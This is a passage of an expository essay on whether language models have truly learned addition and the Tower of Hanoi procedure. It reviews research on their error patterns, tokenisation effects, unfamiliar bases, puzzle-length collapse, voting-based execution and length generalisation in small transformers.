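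The objection works against anyone who invokes performance limits without saying what they are, but a defender who names a limit can be proved wrong. If poor hand control explains why babies drop things, a test that doesn't involve their hands should turn out differently, and it did. If the vocal tract explained why chimpanzees don't talk, sign language should have helped Nim more than it did. Firestone describes a similar case in machines, in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but were at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers ruled out poor image resolution as the cause, and both people and networks had only two answers to choose from. Firestone concludes that the networks really lacked something people have. A similar test for a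 system that fails at long sums is to let it write out its steps, which does for it much of what paper does for a person.

Anyone who explains the failures as slips must also expect a particular pattern of errors. Suppose that a rule-follower slips independently in one column in fifty. It fails about 55 per cent of forty-digit sums, but about two-thirds of those failed sums should contain exactly one slip, with nearly all the other digits right. The slips should occur in early and late columns alike, and should be no more common with zeros or at particular lengths. This pattern does not fit a system whose long answers are wrong from end to end, or wrong in the same way whenever a certain combination of digits comes up, and it fits the calculator that always answers 7 worst of all.

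The alternative, that the system has a wrong procedure, is open to the same charge, since an ingenious enough observer could invent a procedure to match any set of answers. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to prevent this by attributing a bug to a pupil only if it reproduces the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the digits of the wrong ones. They also tried to explain where bugs come from. On their theory, a pupil who is missing a step gets stuck, improvises and carries on. The theory has to generate the bugs that pupils show without generating absurd ones that experienced diagnosticians agree no pupil would have, so a theory that could account for any answer would fail.

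In practice, errors don't always sort cleanly into slips and bugs. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, examined more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. After setting aside errors in recalling number facts, they could explain about two-thirds of the errors by simple changes to the correct procedure. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that diagnostic programs could not diagnose about half of the children. Some of those children may have been making slips, and others may have had bugs that nobody had listed, or several bugs at once. Bugs also come and go over short periods, often without any teaching. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn uses the term "bug migration" for when one bug replaces another. A child who improvises differently each time is neither slipping nor following a fixed wrong procedure,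 and no single test will show which step is missing.

A recurring error doesn't always mean that someone lacks knowledge, either. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a well-known trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. The error is systematic, since the same wording misleads many people, but they would answer correctly if asked directly who built the Ark. So before concluding from a systematic error that someone lacks a rule, an observer should test for the rule in some other way.

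Unlike a child, a program can do thousands of sums without getting tired or learning from the test. But repeating the same sum may show very little. If the program always picks the most likely token, it should normally repeat any mistake, even one with no wider cause. A better test compares different sums that share the suspected difficulty, such as a carry in a particular place, with sums of the same length that lack it.

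## What goes wrong when language models add long numbers?

GPT-3 could add short numbers when OpenAI released it in 2020, but its success depended on how the sum was written. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, showed a later version of the model three solved examples before giving it a hundred sums at each length. When they put commas between the digits, the model failed at sums it could do without them. It regained much, but not all, of its accuracy when the examples worked through each column and showed which digit to write and which to carry. The same worked examples did not improve its accuracy on sums written the usual way.

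A comma doesn't change the addition rule or the number of columns, so GPT-3's trouble with commas suggests that an addition test partly measures how well the model parses the question. Much stronger models have the same problem with much longer numbers.

### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie and colleagues tested addition up to a hundred digits, giving each system 10,000 problems. The systems were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code, and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers ignored commas when marking and accepted a reply with several numbers if one was correct. Even with this lenient marking, most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes at twenty digits. The researchers also tried other prompts, but none did much better.

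They then looked for patterns in the wrong answers, and two kinds of error accounted for most of them. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as though one of them had slid sideways:

```
   correct        shifted one place

    555555           5555550
  + 123456         +  123456
  --------         ---------
    679011           5679006
```

An answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers up to ten places left or right. A random answer would pass that check about 0.002 per cent of the time.

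The other kind is the close carry error. A close carry occurs when a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. The model makes an error if it carries from a 9 or fails to carry from a 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, for example, the units add up to 10, so any answer in the twenties counts as this error.

Misalignment and carry errors together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemma 3 had the lowest share of any model, at 55.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

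A misaligned answer may have almost every digit wrong and still be good evidence that the model can add, because the model has to combine digits and handle carries correctly to match a shifted sum for six digits. A defender of the uniformity argument can reply that writing units under units is the first step of column addition, so a model that can't do it reliably lacks part of the rule. That seems right for a pupil working on paper, but it is less clear for a model whose input is never laid out in columns.

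### Tokens of unequal length

The typical shift is one full token, which suggests that the errors come partly from how numbers are split into tokens. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to read one digit per token, usually shifted a number by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to read three digits per token, most often shifted it by three.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Bie and colleagues checked the misalignment errors of all the models for this pattern and found a marked three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but none in the models whose tokens are single digits.

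GPT-5's accuracy tends to rise at every third length, which casts doubt on a standard that Yan and colleagues proposed. Under that standard, if a system uses a single procedure, its accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer. GPT-5 might use different procedures at different lengths, but the cycle fits better with one procedure that receives cleaner input at some lengths than at others.

The pattern alone doesn't prove that the tokens cause the errors. Bie and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and Strouse used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right, as in 12,345,678, which improved its accuracy. That is better evidence, because only the grouping changed and the sums stayed the same. The harm may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than simply from their length, since the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall.

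### Independent errors in predictable places

Close carry errors are more local, and usually leave most of the answer intact. Bie and colleagues asked whether a model makes them independently, as the formula for accumulating slips assumes. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others, then:

chance of exactly *i* correct close carries before the first error = *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ

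The researchers selected sums with exactly fifteen close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They set *p* for each model from its error rate on these sums, then compared where its first errors fell with the prediction. A model that gradually lost its place would make more of its first errors late in the number than predicted, and a model that mishandled every close carry would always fail at the first. The prediction was often close, and it was closest for Gemma 3. Several models were less likely than predicted to get the last close carry wrong.

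The location of the errors suggests that the models had not learned the procedure, although these results alone look like those of a system that has learned it and occasionally slips. The errors were much more common in columns that add up to 9 or 10 than anywhere else. Someone who adds carelessly from right to left can forget a carry from a 17 as easily as from a 10, and has no special reason to invent a carry from a 9. We would expect errors in those columns from someone who writes the answer from the left and estimates whether a carry is coming.

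*The Lookahead Limitation* describes such an estimate in smaller models, including Mistral-7B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The proposal is that the model looks only one column ahead. Take 145 + 155:

```
   11
   145
 + 155
 -----
   300
```

Consider a model adding two three-digit numbers that both have 1 in the hundreds place and have 4 and 5 in the tens place. The model has to write the hundreds digit first, which is 2 or 3 depending on whether the tens column produces a carry. Because 4 + 5 = 9, the tens column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens columns therefore can't determine the first digit. Those two columns are enough for 147 + 291, because 4 + 9 = 13 produces a carry whatever the units are.

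The researchers tested this with five sets of a hundred sums of three-digit numbers. The models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, and generally had trouble when the tens digits added up to 9, where the carry depends on the ones digits. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that started with 3 would tend to write 391 rather than 301, as if it had chosen the remaining digits to stay near the right total.

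The idea also predicts lower accuracy when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so more column sums leave the next digit uncertain. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4 per cent with two numbers to 87.8 per cent with four, and the models' accuracy fell in much the same way. Llama 3 writes three digits at a time, so in a six-digit answer it has to anticipate a carry from the second group of three. It did well when the first column of that group produced the carry by itself, but its accuracy dropped sharply when that column carried only because of a carry from the column to its right. The researchers also found components inside one model that pass on information about the next column.

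These were small models adding short numbers, and the leading models in the Google test must use a better method. A column's digits add up to 9 about one time in ten. A model that guessed with 50 per cent accuracy whenever this happened would get only about 20 per cent of Google's sums right. Bie and colleagues' error counts imply that their models got at least 46 per cent right overall.

One-digit lookahead also doesn't explain every close carry error. A column can reach 10 as 4 + 5 with a carry coming in, or as 4 + 6 without one, and in the second case the two digits are enough to predict the carry. With random digits, one-digit lookahead could determine the carry in a little under half of all close carries. The Google study counts the two cases together. If someone separated them and found the errors concentrated where the digits add up to 9, that would be strong evidence that the large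 models use a similar estimate.

The errors' independence doesn't show whether they are slips or guesses, because a model that guesses at each doubtful column also makes independent errors. Their location is better evidence, since forgetfulness doesn't explain why they cluster at 9 and 10. So when these models answer directly, they probably approximate the carrying step instead of performing it. They might still perform it when they can write out their steps.

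### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar symbols

Yan and colleagues did prompt their models to work step by step before answering, and still found models that solved A + B but not B + A. The strength of this evidence depends on how the program chose its tokens. The figure of about 20 per cent of pairs applies to small models when the program always took the most likely token, so asking the same question ten times added little.

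On the strictest count, the mismatch occurred in all ten attempts for 8.48 per cent of pairs when the program took the most likely token, but for only 0.104 per cent when it chose partly at random. So in most of the mismatches, the model probably gave a right digit and a wrong one similar probabilities, and the order of the numbers determined which was more likely. This doesn't explain every mismatch. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, had 1,771 persistent mismatches among 50,000 pairs even when tokens were chosen partly at random, and occasional slips can't explain those.

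The results by length are also mixed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 79.2 per cent of nine-digit sums right and 79.0 per cent of thirteen-digit sums. If it slipped at a constant rate in each column, its accuracy should have dropped to about 71 per cent on the longer sums. This plateau is hard to explain by slips alone, though it is less odd than the fall and recovery that Yan and colleagues report for other models.

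The paper's most striking result came from replacing digits with letters. In one version, u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2, e for 6 and c for 9, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt listed the sums of single letters, explained carrying and worked through two examples. The model could look up every step, but scores fell sharply. The abstract gives a ceiling of about 7.5 per cent, but in the full results DeepSeek-V3 reached 16.14 per cent and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, reached 55.99 per cent.

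The same rule applies to letters and digits, so a drop this large is good evidence that most of these models' skill at addition depended on familiar digits. Further training didn't remove that dependence. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its score on them rose from 83 to 97 per cent, but its score with letters fell from 0.58 per cent to zero. When they trained it on sums written in letters instead, it got 30.66 per cent of those right and none of the ordinary ones, perhaps because it had learned to answer in letters.

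Another variation used digits to stand for other digits, so that 0 might mean 1. On numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.43 per cent with letters but 1.30 per cent with the reassigned digits. The drop looks like interference from the digits' usual meanings. People would presumably struggle too if 3 suddenly meant 4, and that would not show that they had never learned to add.

### Adding in base 9

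Other tests keep the usual meaning of each digit and change the base, which is the number at which a column overflows. Everyday numbers use base 10. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the adder carries as soon as a column reaches nine:

```
   11
   27
 + 62
 ----
  100
```

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The units column gives 7 + 2, which is nine, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the adder writes another 0 and carries 1 again. Converting to decimal confirms the answer, since 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9. A model that ignores the base answers 89, which isn't a valid base 9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

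A system that gives a wrong answer in base 9 may still have learned the ordinary rule for addition. Someone who has learned only to carry at ten, and has never heard of bases, would also write 89, but can add ordinary numbers of any length. The error suggests that the system doesn't understand why a carry happens, or doesn't apply what it understands. A correct answer is more informative, because a habit of adding in base 10 doesn't produce it.

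*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test set that pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints some models' attempts at 66 + 50 in base 7. One response gives 116, the ordinary sum. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts back to 146, which is right. The second response shows that the model understands the notation but relies on ordinary addition, so it never carries at seven.

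In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models sums of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base-10 sum at least once. The smallest model solved 8 per cent of the three-digit base-7 sums on its first attempt and 98 per cent within 32 attempts. Adding as if in base 10 would give the right answer to only about 14 per cent of random sums of this size, because it works only when no column reaches seven. So the model could evidently add in base 7, but rarely did so on a given attempt.

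A model can therefore score low on the first attempt even when it has a method, because it seldom carries the method through. These models all date from 2025, and several are small, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 handle unfamiliar bases. But they make it hard to claim that language models in general can only add in base 10.

### Sums with a thousand digits

The newest models do far better at ordinary long addition when they can reason before answering. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models twenty sums at each of five lengths, mostly with reasoning at its highest setting. The description of the set-up mentions no calculators or code for them. Results for five of the models were:

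| Model | 10 to 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Mohsenvand's test used only twenty sums, gave each model one attempt at each, and compared the models with a system of his own. Still, the three leading models made no mistakes at a hundred digits, a length at which the 2025 models often failed. Both the models and the prompts differ from those in the Google study, so written steps may explain only part of the improvement. A reasoning model told to write just the answer may also still work through the sum privately first.

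The models scored low at a thousand digits largely because they ran out of tokens. Each could write at most 32,768 tokens, or about 33 for each column. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed eighteen of the longest sums and ran out of tokens on seventeen of them. Gemini 4 Argon ran out on eight of the eleven it failed. Running out of tokens shows that a model's method uses too much text for the limit, but it is little evidence of whether the method is right.

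GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. GPT-6.1 Sol got three sums wrong over 28,800 columns, or one for every 9,600, which fits a correct procedure with rare slips. The two models' wrong answers differed from the right ones in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could come from a missed carry, while hundreds of wrong digits are more likely to come from dropping or repeating a digit, which shifts every digit after it.

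Writing out steps helps only if the model can carry them out. When Yan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to state the running total at each step of an addition problem written in letters, its accuracy on numbers of up to three digits fell from 55.43 to 29.30 per cent. A stronger model can use written steps to store intermediate results, but the network still does the adding.

### Does calling a calculator count?

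The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually added the numbers with a short Python program. Bie and colleagues found that its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or from miscopying the result.

Whether this system counts as knowing addition depends on whether we include the code interpreter. The model and the interpreter together add long numbers very reliably. The network's own part is to identify the problem as addition, pass on the right numbers and copy out the answer. A person who does the same with a pocket calculator shows that they know what addition is for, but not that they could do it by hand. So if the uniformity argument is about what the network learned, the combined system's success doesn't rebut it. The combined system is still the one to test when deciding whether to trust it with a bill.

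Mohsenvand's own system splits the work between a small language model and an ordinary program. The model takes an image of one column, with two digits and perhaps a carry, and returns the column's sum. The program lines up the numbers, moves from column to column and writes down the results. There are only 242 possible columns, counting those with blanks, and the trained model gets all of them right. The whole system must therefore add numbers of any length correctly, provided that the program works.

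Here the network does all the adding, but the program repeats the step for every column. The guarantee depends on this division of work, because the network receives only the current column. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can give the same guarantee when each step can also read the earlier ones, as happens when a reasoning model writes out its working. For any such set, the proof constructs a model that passes every test but fails on a longer input.

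Code can also help show what the network itself has learned. An examiner could ask the model for a program that adds column by column, using only single-digit sums and a carry. A program that uses Python's built-in addition would reveal little, because Python already has the rule. If the column-by-column program gives the right answers for numbers with thousands of digits, the model has written a finite instruction that covers every length, even if it can't reliably follow that instruction for a hundred columns. The model might have recalled the program from its training data, so the examiner could then ask it to change the program to carry at nine instead of ten, and try 27 + 62.

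## Why did reasoning models fail at large Tower of Hanoi puzzles?

Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required, whereas adding a digit to a sum adds only one column of work. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed at the puzzle with about eight or more disks, which started a dispute about whether the models lacked the procedure or carried it out badly.

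### A short rule with a long solution

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks, *n*:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
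3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player keeps applying the rule until there is only one disk to move. Programmers call such a procedure recursive. If T(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then T(1) = 1 and T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on one peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

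Following the recursive rule means keeping track of several unfinished smaller puzzles at once. A player can avoid this by alternating between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move with another disk. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The player only needs to see the pegs and remember whether they just moved the smallest disk.

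### The collapse at eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move, and each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves in order. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution could pass even if it used more moves than necessary.

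Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 18.2 per cent at eight disks and collapsed at nine. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise, and they kept that conclusion in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

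The suddenness of the collapse is weak evidence, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. Suppose that a player knows the procedure perfectly but slips on average once in 200 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The models' errors don't fit a constant slip rate, although the accuracy of a player with such a rate would collapse over much the same range. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A player who slipped that often would fail nearly half of the five-disk puzzles, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of them. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves in some ten-disk puzzles but went wrong before move 50 in some twelve-disk puzzles. Either something about the larger puzzles raised the error rate,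 or the model did not use the same procedure at every size.

The researchers then gave the models the recursive procedure, written out as an informal program. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less computation than finding one, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. So ignorance of the procedure was probably not the main obstacle. The models had presumably seen the solution many times in training, so seeing it again in the prompt would not have helped them apply it.

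To check that the result was not peculiar to a famous puzzle, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers change places along a row. The instructions didn't help there either. But the procedure for this puzzle tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, without specifying the right one in advance, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have a long search to do. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence of trouble with following a procedure.

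### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, and blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but a thirteen-disk solution does not. Apple's original tests included larger puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues later removed.

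Output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models cut long answers short, citing one model's remark that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not the wrong moves that Apple's simulator found early in the lists.

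Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. Output length therefore does not seem to be the main cause, although the test also made the task harder, because the model had to work out its next moves from a half-finished puzzle instead of continuing its own list.

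Lawsen's objection to River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, held up better. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had tested models on such puzzles and counted their answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but pointed out that the models mostly failed at three pairs already, which takes only 11 crossings.

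Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in Apple's three-pair puzzle, so not all reasoning models shared the failure on that puzzle. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle has an easy pattern. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Nobody breaks the rule because actors always travel with their own agents. Five pairs with a boat for three have no such pattern, so the solver has to search for one of a few workable sequences. More pairs or more moves therefore do not always make a puzzle harder, and anyone who applies the uniformity argument to a puzzle has to check that the larger version calls for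 the same procedure.

Lawsen also replied that models succeed when allowed to write a program. When asked for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy. Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate that accuracy reliably. Shojaee and colleagues do not dispute that models can do this, but they object that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method.

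### Carrying out someone else's plan

A model can choose the wrong move, or choose the right move and then lose track of where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) separates these errors in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping by having models write the new position along with each move. When a model lists only its moves, it has to keep track of the position without writing it down.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves for another forty lines without detecting the error, and reported at move 63 that it had finished. Solving a seven-disk puzzle takes at least 127 moves, while 63 is the minimum for six disks.

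Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that failures like those in Apple's study are failures of execution. They say the models in that study knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. But following it for many moves doesn't show that they knew it, because the whole six-disk solution is also the first 63 moves of the ten-disk solution, and a model that had memorised it could make those moves without knowing how to go on. The paper's own experiment is better evidence, because it gives the model everything it needs to know.

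The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

Nearly all the models in the first test almost always got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without written working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake could not by itself produce the decline.

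To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of their own, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but they did worse as the number of wrong answers in it increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less susceptible to it. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong total is a likely continuation of a text full of wrong totals.

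The rising error rate therefore had an identifiable cause, and removing that cause kept the largest models accurate. Deleting the earlier turns from the model's input also reduced the error rate. Someone who saw only how often a model failed after 15 turns might have concluded that it can't add two-digit numbers.

The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because they do not see their earlier reasoning.

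Reasoning also lets a model complete more steps in one go. When the researchers named many words at once and required 80 per cent accuracy, models that answered directly could handle no more than about six. GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's score would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. This task is only loosely comparable to the Tower of Hanoi, because numbers can be added in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position after the previous move.

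These models are from 2025, and the best reasoning models may no longer fail at eight disks. In Mohsenvand's 2026 test, the best models got most thousand-digit sums right, and such sums have about as many columns as a ten-disk puzzle has moves.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported solving the twenty-disk puzzle without an error in more than a million moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rather than a powerful reasoning model, and called it afresh for every move.

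Each call contained a strategy for even numbers of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the position that would follow. An ordinary program then did three things:

- It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these were more often wrong.
- It kept asking the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
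- It passed the winning position to the next call.

If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, then:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)³)

If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly fail.

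Voting removes occasional slips but not systematic errors. If the model usually gave the wrong move in some position, more votes would only make that move more likely to win. The perfect run therefore shows that in every position along the way, GPT-4.1 mini was more likely to apply the strategy correctly than to make any particular mistake. Its error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so a position with twenty disks seems no harder for the model than one with fewer, as long as it doesn't have to keep its place in a long solution.

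So the model is competent at applying a stated rule to a single position. The researchers supplied the strategy, although they report that models most often suggest the same one themselves. The program stored the position, counted the votes and controlled when to query the model again. Meyerson and colleagues state that they set out to test execution separately from insight, and that a conventional program could solve the puzzle.

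GPT-4.1 mini's success also suggests why Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. GPT-4.1 mini also received a strategy and the previous move, so it did not have to work out which part of a recursive solution it had reached. This is only a likely explanation, because the two experiments differ in other ways, including the voting. Giving Gemini the same strategy and previous move, but no votes, would test it.

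### Does stating a procedure count as knowing it?

If a model can write a correct program for fifteen disks but can't list 255 moves, it can state a procedure that it can't reliably carry out. Zhang (2025) gives a simpler example in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, both gave correct instructions, and Claude correctly compared the same two numbers as an example.

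Zhang thinks that models learn to explain procedures and to carry them out as separate patterns, and that nothing makes the explanation guide the calculation. On this view, models that answer directly can only approximate exact operations, and written working gets around this limitation without removing it. But Claude got the comparison right when it went through the steps, so it could carry out the procedure and failed to use it when asked directly, which is a less drastic failure than being unable to carry it out.

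An examiner could again change the task to guard against programs recalled from training data, for example by forbidding moves between the first and third pegs, so that every disk has to stop at the middle peg. The recursive solution then takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves instead of 2ⁿ − 1. A model that writes correct programs for several such variations, including some it is unlikely to have seen, has more than a memorised text. It seems reasonable to say that it knows the rule, even if it loses track of the disks after fifty moves and so shouldn't be relied on to make the moves itself. A person may similarly know how to solve the puzzle but be unable to do it blindfolded.

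*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on carrying out procedures instead of describing them. The tasks use strings of symbols that follow exact rules, such as a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of such strings by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Some sets need only a fixed amount of memory. Others need a stack, which stores unfinished steps in order and is also used in the recursive Hanoi solution. The models have to write out the machine's steps as well as the answer.

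Performance fell as the tasks moved up the hierarchy, and the models had particular trouble with deep recursion and tracking a changing state. But scores kept improving as the researchers allowed more computation, without reaching a fixed limit. Dong and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to inefficiency rather than an absolute limit on what the models can do, although they estimate that reliable performance would require an impractical amount of computation. We would expect steady improvement from a model that has a workable procedure but often fails to complete it, but it could also come from a model that has only part of the procedure and sometimes finds the rest by trial and error.

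## Can a network trained on short sums learn to add long ones?

Outsiders can't inspect the text that commercial language models were trained on, so they don't know how many long sums it contained. Researchers who train a small network from scratch choose every example. If the network adds well up to the longest numbers in its training and fails just beyond them, they know that it had never seen numbers of that length and that no other text affected the result. Such networks are therefore the cleanest test of the uniformity argument. Early ones mostly failed to add longer numbers, and later ones have succeeded largely because researchers changed how the numbers are presented.

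### Early failures

In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues concluded that their transformers could not learn rules of addition that were independent of the lengths of the numbers in training. Their models wrote a place-value marker after each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". In a sixty-digit answer, one model trained on numbers of up to thirty digits counted the markers down correctly from 10e60 to 10e38. It then skipped ten places to 10e27, moving from markers absent from its training sums to ones that had appeared in them, and counted correctly from there to the end.

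More training data didn't help. The same model got between 20 and 50 per cent of sixty-digit sums right whether it trained on 100,000 examples or 10 million. With longer training, accuracy at the trained lengths always reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall.

### Why finding the right digits is harder than adding them

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides addition into two tasks: finding each pair of digits with the same place value, and adding them with any carry. The second has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and short sums cover them all. The first changes with length, because if each digit is one token, the digits in a pair are *n* + 1 tokens apart in a sum of two *n*-digit numbers. That distance is four tokens in 147 + 291 and 101 in a sum of hundred-digit numbers. A network trained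 on up to forty digits has never had to pair digits more than 41 tokens apart.

Most transformers also receive a position encoding, which gives information about each token's position. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position. The lists for positions that no training example reaches stay untrained, like the connections from the last digit in Marcus's network.

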